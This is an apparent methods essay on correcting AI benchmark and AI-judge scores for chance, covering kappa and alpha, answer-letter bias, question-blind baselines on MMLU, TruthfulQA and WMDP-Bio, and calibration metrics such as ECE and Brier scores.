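The Peirce score that Collot and colleagues recommend is itself corrected for chance, so they go too far when they also argue that such correction is irrelevant if the true labels are known. Their actual objection is to kappa's dependence on base rates.

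Other researchers choose kappa because they consider it robust to unequal base rates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with signs of psychosis, prefers it to F1 for this reason. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), on errors in reading satellite images, makes a similar case and reports accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation. The two groups mean different things by "robust". Kappa is zero at any base rate for a judge who always picks the common label, but its value for a judge with real skill changes with the base rate.

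### AI judges with high agreement and low kappa

Sometimes there are no true labels, and researchers can only check whether judges agree with themselves or each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this for six AI judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The judges rated 300 chatbot answers on matters such as financial advice and automated decisions, and 56 on violence and other overt harms, each in English and five translations. The criteria included whether the answer was safe and whether it was a refusal. The researchers' main coefficient was Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Scott's pi that allows more than two labellers.

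On the advice questions, the judge Command-A gave the same verdict on refusal in 99.89% of comparisons between languages, yet its alpha was 0.00. A single stray label would produce these numbers. With 300 answers in six languages, there are 1,800 verdicts and 4,500 comparisons between two versions of the same answer. If one verdict was "refusal", it differed from the verdicts on the five other versions of that answer, so 0.11% of comparisons disagreed. Placing that label at random would cause the same amount of disagreement, which makes alpha zero. GPT-4o-mini never varied its verdict, so its alpha is undefined.

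The sample contained almost no refusals, so we can't tell from it whether Command-A, the judge, would recognise them consistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that unequal label frequencies can lower alpha even when judges usually agree. They also argue, correctly, that high raw agreement isn't evidence of reliability in such cases either.

A low alpha can also mean real disagreement. When the six judges rated whether the English advice was safe, any two of them agreed 73.8% of the time on average, and alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't be giving it, while the others rated most of it safe. On the answers about violence, the judges agreed 92.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. Raw agreement and the count of the rarer label are enough to show whether a low alpha comes from real disagreement or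 from one label being rare, so it makes sense to publish both next to the coefficient.

Chance doesn't always explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, where human experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers and picked a winner or declared a tie. The judges matched the humans 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance agreement of about one third, which is too low to explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, matched the humans 84.9% of the time. Correcting that for one-third chance agreement gives 0.77, but its kappa was 0.51, which would require expected agreement of 69%.

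The likely explanation is that the raw match rate leaves out comparisons that the humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. RewardBench has no ties and puts the better answer first or second at random, so chance agreement is 50%. GPT-5.4 matched its labels 94.0% of the time, which corrects to 0.88, nearly the same as the kappa of 0.879 that Norman and colleagues report.

Working backwards like this is a useful check, because e can be calculated from raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and says that such gaps arise when one rating dominates. Those figures imply an expected agreement of about 51%. If there were two possible ratings, that is almost exactly the 50% expected when both are equally common.

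### Letter preferences and unbalanced answer keys

Some models favour certain answer letters on multiple-choice tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested LLaMA-30B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each of the four letters correct 250 times. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When they moved every correct answer to A, its accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%.

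They also tested whether models prefer certain letters or certain places in the list. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they measured how much its success at finding the correct answer varied with the letter labeling that answer. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the fourth option, reduced this variation only slightly, from 5.5 points to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the answer text reduced it to 1.0, so this model's preference was mostly for letters. Some other models, such as LLaMA-30B, still showed a clear preference for position.

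Whether a letter preference affects the chance level depends on the answer key. Suppose a guesser picks letter j with probability g_j, and letter j is correct on a share s_j of the questions. The guesser's expected accuracy is

Σ s_j g_j

If every letter is correct equally often, each s_j is 1/k, so the sum is 1/k regardless of letter preference. Cohen's expected agreement is the same sum, so kappa equals the uniform-chance coefficient on a balanced key. Scott's pi is unsuitable here because it counts the letter preference itself as disagreement. On a balanced four-option key, someone who always answers A gets 25% right, which is the chance rate, but has a pi of −0.33.

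MMLU's correct answers are not spread evenly across the four letters. Zheng and colleagues count the correct answers in its social science questions as 21.7% A, 23.4% B, 23.8% C and 31.1% D. Always answering D therefore scores 31.1%, which the ordinary correction turns into 8.1% instead of zero. A guesser who chose letters in LLaMA-30B's proportions would score 24.1%, slightly below the usual chance level of 25%, because that model picks D less often than D is correct. Over all of MMLU, D is correct 26.9% of the time, so always choosing the same letter scores at most about two points above 25%.

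Cohen's kappa would remove this advantage, since someone who always answers D has an expected agreement of 31.1% and a kappa of zero. Shuffling the options is better still, because it makes the chance level 1/k by design and nobody has to estimate it from the model's answers. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that MMLU scores are affected by how likely models are to choose each answer letter, and compares this to human test-taking strategies such as "guess A if uncertain". It proposes a variant of MMLU to separate this habit from performance on the task.

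Shuffling works only if nothing else in the prompt gives away the position of the answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA, 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one of them randomly marked correct. Knowledge can't help, so the chance level is 25%. They tested 13 open models with five worked examples in the prompt. In most runs, they put the correct answer in the same position in every example and test question. No model averaged less than 40%, and some had median scores above 95%.

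A fixed letter preference can't explain those averages. Suppose the correct answer is always A in one run, always B in the next, and so on. A model that picks letters at fixed rates scores g_A in the first run and g_B in the second, and its four scores add up to 100%, so they average 25%. The models must have picked up the pattern in the examples, and Nowak and colleagues found that some, such as GPT-OSS, referred to those examples in their reasoning. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full answer text, median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models then came close to 25%, but others stayed around 50%.

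Kappa can't distinguish copying from knowledge in a run where every correct answer is C. Raw accuracy and expected agreement both equal the share of questions on which the model answers C, so kappa is zero for a model that copies the examples. It would also be zero on real questions for a model that knows 90% of the answers. Pooling the four runs makes each letter correct a quarter of the time, so expected agreement is 25%, and a model with 95% accuracy on nonsense questions gets a kappa of 0.93.

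### False skill from pooling

The same thing can happen on a benchmark with fair questions and properly shuffled options if some questions have more options than others. With equal numbers of two-option and ten-option questions, guessing uniformly at random gives 30% accuracy on average.

Now compute Cohen's kappa over all the questions together. A is the correct answer on half of the two-option questions and a tenth of the ten-option ones, or 30% overall, and so is B. Each of the letters C to J is correct on 5%. The guesser uses the letters at the same rates, so expected agreement is

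2 × 0.30² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.20

and kappa is (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.125. A guesser with no knowledge appears to have some skill.

The 20% expected agreement is too low because pooling the letters assumes a guesser who might answer G on a question that offers only A and B. A model therefore gets a higher kappa just for seeing how many options a question has. Kappa also depends on what the options are called. If the two-option questions used "true" and "false" instead of A and B, expected agreement would drop to 15% and kappa would rise to 0.18.

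The error is smaller for more accurate models. If a model chooses each letter about as often as it appears in the answer key, pooled kappa exceeds the correct value, (A − 0.30)/0.70, by 0.18 times the share of wrong answers, or 1.8 points at 90% accuracy.

Hamill and Juras described this problem for weather forecasts in *Measuring Forecast Skill* (2006). They imagined two islands with different climates, and forecasts drawn at random from each island's own climate. Such forecasts contain no information about tomorrow's weather beyond the local average. But when they pooled the islands, several standard scores, including the Brier skill score for probability forecasts, still showed skill, and this apparent skill increased with the difference between the climates.

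The effect can be large. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in one place and 10% in another, and a forecaster predicts rain at random at each place's usual rate. The forecasts are right 82% of the time in both places, which equals the agreement expected by chance, so the Heidke score is zero in each. If we pool equal numbers of days from both places, rain falls on half of all days, expected agreement drops to 50%, and the Heidke score rises to 0.64. The Peirce score is also 0.64, so switching from kappa to balanced accuracy doesn't help.

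Safety benchmarks built from several datasets carry the same risk. In the security benchmark *Gate AI*, for example, the share of attacks ranges from 0% to 100% across datasets. If a benchmark combined two datasets of equal size, one with 95% attacks and one with 5%, a detector that recognised only the datasets' formatting could flag everything in the first and nothing in the second. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy would both be 95%, and its pooled kappa would be 0.90. Within either dataset, kappa would be zero and balanced accuracy 50%, because the detector can't tell an attack from a harmless request.

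The remedy is to compute expected agreement within each group before combining. If group g holds a share w_g of the questions and has an expected agreement of e_g, the average to use is E = Σ w_g e_g, and the corrected score is

(A − E)/(1 − E)

For the two-option and ten-option questions, E is half of 50% plus half of 10%, or 30%, and the guesser's score returns to zero. With shuffled options, e_g is 1/k, and this formula is the pooled correction. Averaging the groups' kappas, weighted by their numbers of questions, instead gives the per-question correction, which also avoids crediting a guesser with skill.

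When the groups are datasets with different base rates, e_g has to be calculated from each dataset's label counts. A dataset with no attacks, like some of those in *Gate AI*, has no detection rate, so balanced accuracy and the Peirce score are undefined, and kappa is zero or undefined whatever the detector does. Such a dataset can be used only to measure the false-alarm rate, which is best reported on its own.

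## Can a model beat chance without reading the question?

When we use 1/k as the chance level, we assume that someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell the options apart, but often they can. If the right answer tends to be the longest option, a guesser who notices this will beat 1/k without knowing anything about the subject.

Researchers measure this with a question-blind baseline, which is the accuracy of a method that is given the answer options but not the question. If the baseline is well above 1/k on questions with k options, the options contain clues to the answer. These clues may come from flaws in how people wrote the options or from real information about the subject.

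### Ways to measure the baseline

The easiest method is a fixed rule, such as always picking the longest option. An evaluator can also show a language model the options alone and ask it to choose, or train a classifier on the options of some questions and test it on the rest.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared fixed rules with prompting a model on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exams for judges. Picking the longest option scored 27.8%, and picking the option with the most words scored 30.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given each set of options in eight random orders, scored 38.3%. A search for the options' wording in 280,059 legal texts found the right answer only 12.8% of the time, which counts against Ovcharov's first suspicion that the right answers were quotations from the law. Haiku more likely did better than the rules because wrong options often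 read like implausible law, which a word count can't detect.

Training a model to answer from the options alone can reveal more clues than prompting it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro. It scored 23% when they prompted it and 41% after they trained it on such options. Both scores are lower bounds on how much the options reveal, because a better method might find clues that these missed.

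A model can also get a high blind score by favoring letters that are correct more often than others. On part of the Ukrainian exam, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% blind, but it answered A 92% of the time, and its letter preferences alone would have given it 28.7%. Ovcharov therefore subtracts the score expected from each model's letter preferences before concluding that the model got any information from the options.

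### TruthfulQA, before and after its repair

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, originally had a multiple-choice version in which each question had one true answer and several false ones. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja analysed 256 of its questions and found two tricks for answering them without reading the question.

One trick is to rule out any answer that implies another. If "Jesus turned water into wine" were true, "water can be turned into wine" would also be true. Only one option can be correct, so the answer about Jesus can be ruled out. The other trick is to pick the odd one out, because many of the false answers are variations on the same misconception.

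Random guessing would score 22.4% on these questions, and always picking the odd one out scored 73%. Turner and Kurzeja then combined both tricks in a decision tree that guesses among the options left by whichever trick rules out more. They calculated that it would score 79.6% if it applied the tricks perfectly, though they later noted a logical error that may make this figure slightly too high. The version they built used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks and scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored about 60% at its release in 2023.

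Correcting for uniform guessing barely helps here. With a chance level of 22.4%, the correction lowers the score from 66.6% to 57%, so a program that never saw a question still gets credit for more than half of the answers.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a two-option version that pairs a true answer with a false one, and they tried to match the two in length and format. They also argued that models had not exploited the old version much. Scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and nearly all models did better on the new one. The creators reasoned that strong models should have done better on the old version if its extra false answers had provided useful clues.

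That last argument leaves out the chance levels. Guessing scores 50% on average on the new version and about 22% on the old one, so a model could use clues in the old version and still score higher on the new one. Suppose it gets 75% on the new version and 70% on the old. Corrected for chance, its scores are 50% and 61%, which suggests that the extra options helped. The close correlation is better evidence, at least that the old rankings were sound, but it would also appear if stronger models were better at using clues.

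Another reason to think early results were less affected is that the original scoring method computed the probability of each answer separately. The options never appeared together in the model's input, so it couldn't compare them to pick the odd one out. Showing all the options together became common later.

Reducing the number of options to two didn't solve the problem, because the new version had clues of its own. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues reported that their trained classifier scored 83% on it without seeing the questions, or 66% after correcting for chance. This doesn't prove that the new version is worse than the old one, since Chandak and colleagues trained a model and Turner and Kurzeja only prompted one.

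In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) identified some of the clues. They described each answer in the 790 pairs by six surface features, including its length, the number of negations and how much it hedged. Using these features, a simple statistical classifier labelled answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. About a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

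The correct answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. This is partly because the benchmark asks about things that people wrongly believe. It is still a problem for the score, because a model that has learned to say "no" to surprising claims will look knowledgeable.

Namjoo and colleagues also applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. They measured leakage by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and only 0.509 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It was 0.973 for the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented answers. In that part, invented answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, so a model could do very well by flagging long answers as invented.

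### More options, more clues

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder to guess than MMLU. Its creators used GPT-4 Turbo to write additional wrong answers, raising the usual number of options from four to ten. This table adds chance-corrected values to the scores of the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
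| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The classifier's raw accuracy is slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though uniform guessing scores 15 points lower on MMLU-Pro. After correction for chance, the classifier scores about 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. Adding options lowered the nominal chance level but made the benchmark easier to guess for anyone who had learned the clues. The 34% assumes a chance level of 10%, and some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options. The published option counts allow a chance level of at most 14%, which would still give a corrected score of 31%.

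In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, nine options give an entropy change in joules per kelvin, but the right answer is "0" with no unit. In another, the right answer lists six parts of a cell, while most of the others list three. Chandak and colleagues suspect that such clues are more common when language models write the options. SuperGPQA, which also relied on language models, fits this pattern.

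Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise on half of its test questions. This weakens the comparison, because part of the difference would come from the training material if it resembled the test more closely for MMLU-Pro than for MMLU.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. They counted a question as having a shortcut if the models' majority answer was right but the guessed question didn't match the real one. By this measure, 12% of the questions had shortcuts in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

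However, a lucky guess also meets both conditions, and lucky guesses are more common with four options than with ten. Although the share is 12% on both benchmarks, real shortcuts therefore probably account for more of it on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, where more of it is luck. Balepur and colleagues also found that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, which would make guessing easier.

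Their method had a much larger effect on TruthfulQA. The models answered 83% of the questions blind, but the method counted only 6% as answered with shortcuts. TruthfulQA's answers often repeat much of the question, so the models could usually reconstruct it. But 6% probably understates what a guesser could exploit. A model that has worked out the question can still choose its answer by a surface clue, and guessing from Namjoo and colleagues' six features scores well above chance without reconstructing the question.

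### WMDP-Bio and the questions left after filtering

Question-blind baselines matter especially for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a low score is supposed to be reassuring. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Researchers use it to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model or removed it.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is right in 42% of WMDP-Bio's questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. It also describes a test of Gemma 2B, a small model, on all 24 orders of the options. The model got 172 questions right in every order, and it still got 39 of those right in every order without seeing the question. Shuffling can't remove clues in the content of the options, because the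 clues move with the text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. To test these models fairly, they first looked for questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% this way, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to between 33% and 40%.

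All three models were right on the same 405 questions. Three independent guessers would all be right on about 20 questions, and three models with these accuracies would all be right on about 180 if their successes were unrelated. The overlap suggests that the models were using many of the same clues or the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions, which left 868.

The table gives their results for one model trained on unfiltered data and two trained on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it used a classifier to bring back some of those documents. Lower scores mean the model has less of the unwanted knowledge.

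| Training data | All 1,273, raw | All, corrected | Remaining 868, raw | Remaining, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 24.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 19.9% | 34.7% | 12.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 21.5% | 33.9% | 11.8% |

The published figures for the strong filter are slightly inconsistent. Its scores on the removed questions (49.1%) and the remaining ones average to 39.3% overall, not the published 39.9%. Using 39.3% would make the corrected score 19.0%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

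On the remaining questions, the strongly filtered model kept 80% of the unfiltered model's performance when measured by raw accuracy, but 53% after correction for chance, about the same as on the full set. Raw accuracy therefore makes the filter look much less effective than it was.

The strong filter has the lower score on the full set of questions, by 1.2 points, but the weak filter has the lower score on the remaining 868, by 0.8 points, or seven questions. The standard error of each score on those 868 questions is about 1.6 points, so the second gap doesn't show that the weak filter works better. The gap on the full set is no more reliable.

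### Is 25% still the right chance level?

Removing the 405 questions didn't get rid of all the clues. Llama 3.3 70B had answered 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 correct answers on the remaining 868 questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 32B.

The filtered models saw the questions and scored 33.9% and 34.7% on this subset, hardly more than Llama 3.3 scored without seeing them. Their corrected scores of 12% to 13% could therefore come largely from clues in the options. The comparison doesn't rule out some knowledge of the subject, because Llama 3.3 is ten times larger and may have recognised some right answers through biology that the filtered models never learned.

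Filtering can also push a guesser's score below 25%. Suppose a clue points to one option in 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and is right in 300 of them. A model with no knowledge that follows the clue and guesses on the other 600 questions would average 300 + 150 = 450 right answers, or 45%. If an evaluator removes the 300 questions where the clue is right, the model gets the remaining 100 clue questions wrong and still averages 150 right answers on the other 600, so its expected score falls to 150 out of 700, or 21.4%. Correcting with 25% would then understate the knowledge of any model that relies on the clue when it is unsure.

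O'Brien and colleagues produced the reduced WMDP-Bio by removing every question that all three models got right. If the three models agree on an option in a remaining question, that option must therefore be wrong. A model that chooses among the options in the same way will score worse than a uniform guesser on those questions. It may do better on questions where the three disagreed, so its true chance level could be above or below 25%.

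Ovcharov's exam questions show both effects. He removed every question that Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's blind accuracy was 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Filtering with one model can therefore leave many questions that a stronger model can still answer blind.

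Chandak and colleagues found something similar with GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. Models prompted with the options alone did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a classifier trained on the options did better, with an accuracy of 93% compared with 87%. Namjoo and colleagues cleaned up the two-option TruthfulQA, cutting it from 790 pairs to 476. This reduced their classifier's AUC to 0.528, but they chose which pairs to keep so that those same six features would be of little use in predicting the answer.

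Replacing the wrong options can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov swapped them for answers that were correct for other exam questions, so that every option read like real law, Claude Sonnet 4.6's blind accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. The right answer now looked less likely than the others, and anyone who knew this could use it as a clue.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to limit shortcuts by keeping 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options and scoring the probability of each answer separately, adjusted for length. The filtered models scored about at chance on these questions, which supports the idea that comparing options had raised their multiple-choice scores. However, *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that adjusting for length often favours long answers. Long answers are right unusually often on WMDP-Bio, so this bias should raise scores there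 and is unlikely to explain why the filtered models did so poorly.

Length clues may also affect tests of whether an attack can restore knowledge that developers have removed from a model. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines such an attack on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven (14%). The sample is too small to prove much, but the attack may have partly restored the model's ability to guess from answer length.

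### Should the blind score replace 1/k?

One could correct a score using question-blind accuracy as the chance level. For a model with 90% raw accuracy on MMLU-Pro, using Chandak and colleagues' 41% instead of 10% lowers the corrected score from 88.9% to 83.1%. This correction would be right if, on questions it can't answer, the model guessed from the options as well as the trained classifier does, but we can't determine that from a blind score.

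Subtracting the blind score can be a mistake even when it comes from the model being tested. The table shows two models that each know 60% of the answers on a four-option benchmark and score 47.5% when they see only the options. Model A uses surface clues, which reveal 30% of the answers regardless of what it knows. Model B ignores such clues but recognises the right answer from the options alone for half of the questions it knows. Both guess on the rest.

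| | Model A: surface clues | Model B: real knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with options only | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy with the question | 79% | 70% |
| Corrected with 25% | 72% | 60% |
| Corrected with 47.5% | 60% | 42.9% |

The blind baseline is the right correction for model A, which gets too much credit under 1/k. But 1/k is right for model B, because the blind baseline removes 17 points of real knowledge. Apart from lucky guesses, model B succeeds blind only on questions it would have answered correctly anyway, so recognising those answers doesn't help it on the questions it doesn't know.

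Real models seem to do some of both. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read 180 explanations that models gave for their blind answers to school science questions. Some explanations relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When they tried to guess the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, although these explanations passed three standard checks.

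Models might also beat chance without reading the question because they remember the exam, since the Ukrainian exam was public before developers trained the strongest models. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option from each question and asking models to reproduce its wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But when they had to answer without the question text, neither model did better on those items than on the others, so memory probably doesn't explain much of their success.

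Some evidence also suggests that models don't use every available clue. In their *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues gave ten models the full questions. On TruthfulQA, the models averaged 60% on questions with shortcuts and 78% on the others. The questions with shortcuts may have been harder, but the models clearly weren't getting easy points from them. Across the 12 benchmarks in the audit, dropping the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

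Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, directly tested when the options matter, using AI agents that search through videos for answers. On LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, one agent scored 82.3% when it had the options from the start and 79.2% when it saw them only after finishing its search. When it had to write its own answers, one AI judge marked 59% of them correct and another marked 53%. The options therefore helped mostly at the final choice and did little to guide the search. The agent could still have made that choice using either clues in the options or evidence from the video.

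It makes more sense to keep 1/k as the chance level and publish the same model's blind score next to it. Correcting with each gives a rough range for what the model knows, as with models A and B, and the range is often narrow for strong models. On the exam questions that Ovcharov kept, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 51.5% without it. Its corrected score is 94.4% using 1/k and 91.3% using the blind score.

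The range can also be too wide to be useful. On a sample of 200 questions that Ovcharov rejected because Haiku could usually answer them without reading them, Haiku scored 80.0% without the question and 80.5% with it. Its corrected score is 74% if the chance level is set at 25%, but 2.5% if it is set at Haiku's 80.0% score without the question. Scores on questions like these can't distinguish legal knowledge from a learned sense of what a right answer looks like.

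## How do option counts and base rates distort calibration scores?

Many benchmarks record a model's confidence as well as whether its answer was right. The confidence can be a number the model writes down or the probability it gives to its preferred option. Scores that evaluate this confidence also depend on the number of options, and they don't all move in the same direction as that number changes.

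### Three ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. With N answers in total and n_b of them in bin b, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|

where acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence there. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence, that bin has a gap of 20 points.

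The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability, so lower is better. The chosen-answer form looks only at the confidence q in the option the model picked. With x as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a question scores

(q − x)²

The all-options form adds up the squared errors for every option on the list:

Σ (q_j − y_j)²

where q_j is the probability given to option j, and y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses this form, which runs from 0 to 2.

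Logarithmic loss is −ln q, where q is now the probability given to the right option. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the same quantity without the minus sign. According to its *Scores FAQ*, anyone who gave 0% to what happened scores minus infinity.

Now take a guesser who picks uniformly among k options and honestly states a confidence of 1/k.

| Score | Formula | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
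|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, chosen answer | (1/k)(1 − 1/k) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, all options | 1 − 1/k | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic loss | ln k | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.30 |

A guesser that states 1/k confidence on questions with k options is right exactly as often as it states, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A low ECE is therefore no evidence of knowledge. In a real test, the guesser's ECE would be slightly above zero, because random error moves its accuracy away from 1/k and ECE counts gaps in either direction. Over 100 questions, its ECE averages about 0.04 with two options per question and 0.024 with ten.

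The two Brier forms rank the guesser's results in opposite orders, with ten options scoring best on the chosen-answer form and two options scoring best on the all-options form. The chosen-answer form measures how well someone predicts whether their own answer is right, which is easy for a guesser who is wrong 90% of the time, as happens with ten options. The all-options form measures how far the probabilities are from the truth, and that distance is greater with ten options than with two.

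The chosen-answer form is a poor way to compare models with different accuracies. A model that answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, and states a as its confidence every time, scores a(1 − a). The worst value is 0.25, at 50% accuracy. A model that guesses at random on ten-option questions, with 10% confidence each time, scores 0.09, so it appears to beat an equally well-calibrated model that gets half of them right.

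It also makes 0.25 the wrong baseline when there are more than two options. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 29 small language models on facts such as where a person died. It uses the chosen-answer form and describes 0.25 as the random baseline, which is the score from always stating 50% confidence. But most of its questions come from sets that average 6.5 options, and the rest have 60. Someone who guessed at random and stated their true chance of being right would score about 0.13 with six or seven options and 0.02 with 60. One of the weakest models, opt-125m, had an accuracy of 15.6% and a Brier score of 0.241, which looks slightly better than the 0.25 baseline. If it had stated 15.6% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.132.

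*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the all-options score by the number of outcomes, which gives a uniform forecast 0.25 with two outcomes and 0.09 with ten. This reverses the order again, so the uniform forecast gets a lower score on the ten-outcome question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) doesn't divide, and it lists the uniform forecast's score, 1 − 1/k, for each question so readers can see what score guessing would get.

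*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes static calibration error, which bins the probabilities for every answer class instead of only the chosen one. Suppose a guesser claims to be certain every time. The ordinary ECE is 0.5 with two options and 0.9 with ten. The static version, averaged over the options, is 0.5 with two and 0.18 with ten, because most of the ten options get a probability of zero and are in fact wrong. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which version it used and how many options the questions had.

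### Errors that cancel

A pooled ECE can be zero even when a model is poorly calibrated on every type of question. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and 100 ten-option questions, all with 60% confidence, and gets 50 of the two-option questions and 70 of the ten-option questions right. It is overconfident by 10 points on the two-option questions and underconfident by 10 points on the ten-option questions. But it gets 120 of the 200 questions right, or 60%, so the calibration error for that confidence bin is zero.

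The chosen-answer Brier score doesn't reveal the problem by itself either. It is 0.26 for the two-option answers and 0.22 for the others. The average is 0.24, the same as for a model with 60% accuracy in both groups. But stating 50% and 70% instead would lower the average to 0.23, so an evaluator who tries a separate confidence level for each option count would notice the problem.

Unequal base rates cause the same kind of cancellation. In the earlier example, it rains on 90% of days in one place and 10% in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 40 points in each place, but has an ECE of zero if both places contribute the same number of days.

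The remedy is to calculate ECE separately for each option count, or for each group with its own base rate, and then average the results, weighted by the number of questions. With the same bins, this average can never be lower than the pooled ECE. But each bin holds fewer answers, so random error inflates the result more.

Calculating ECE for each dataset before averaging prevents overconfidence on one dataset from offsetting underconfidence on another. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, which compares methods for predicting whether a model's long chain of reasoning ended in a right answer. The datasets include competition mathematics with free-form answers, medical multiple-choice questions and MMLU-Pro. The best method had an average ECE of 0.148. Even with this averaging, errors can cancel within a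 dataset such as MMLU-Pro, whose questions don't all have the same number of options.

### The lowest possible confidence

If a model's probabilities for k options add up to 1, its preferred option must have a probability of at least 1/k. Confidence in the chosen answer can therefore range from 50% to 100% with two options and from 10% to 100% with ten. A bin at 30–40% can contain ten-option answers but no two-option ones, so the mix of questions changes along the confidence scale. This change alone may bend a chart of accuracy against confidence.

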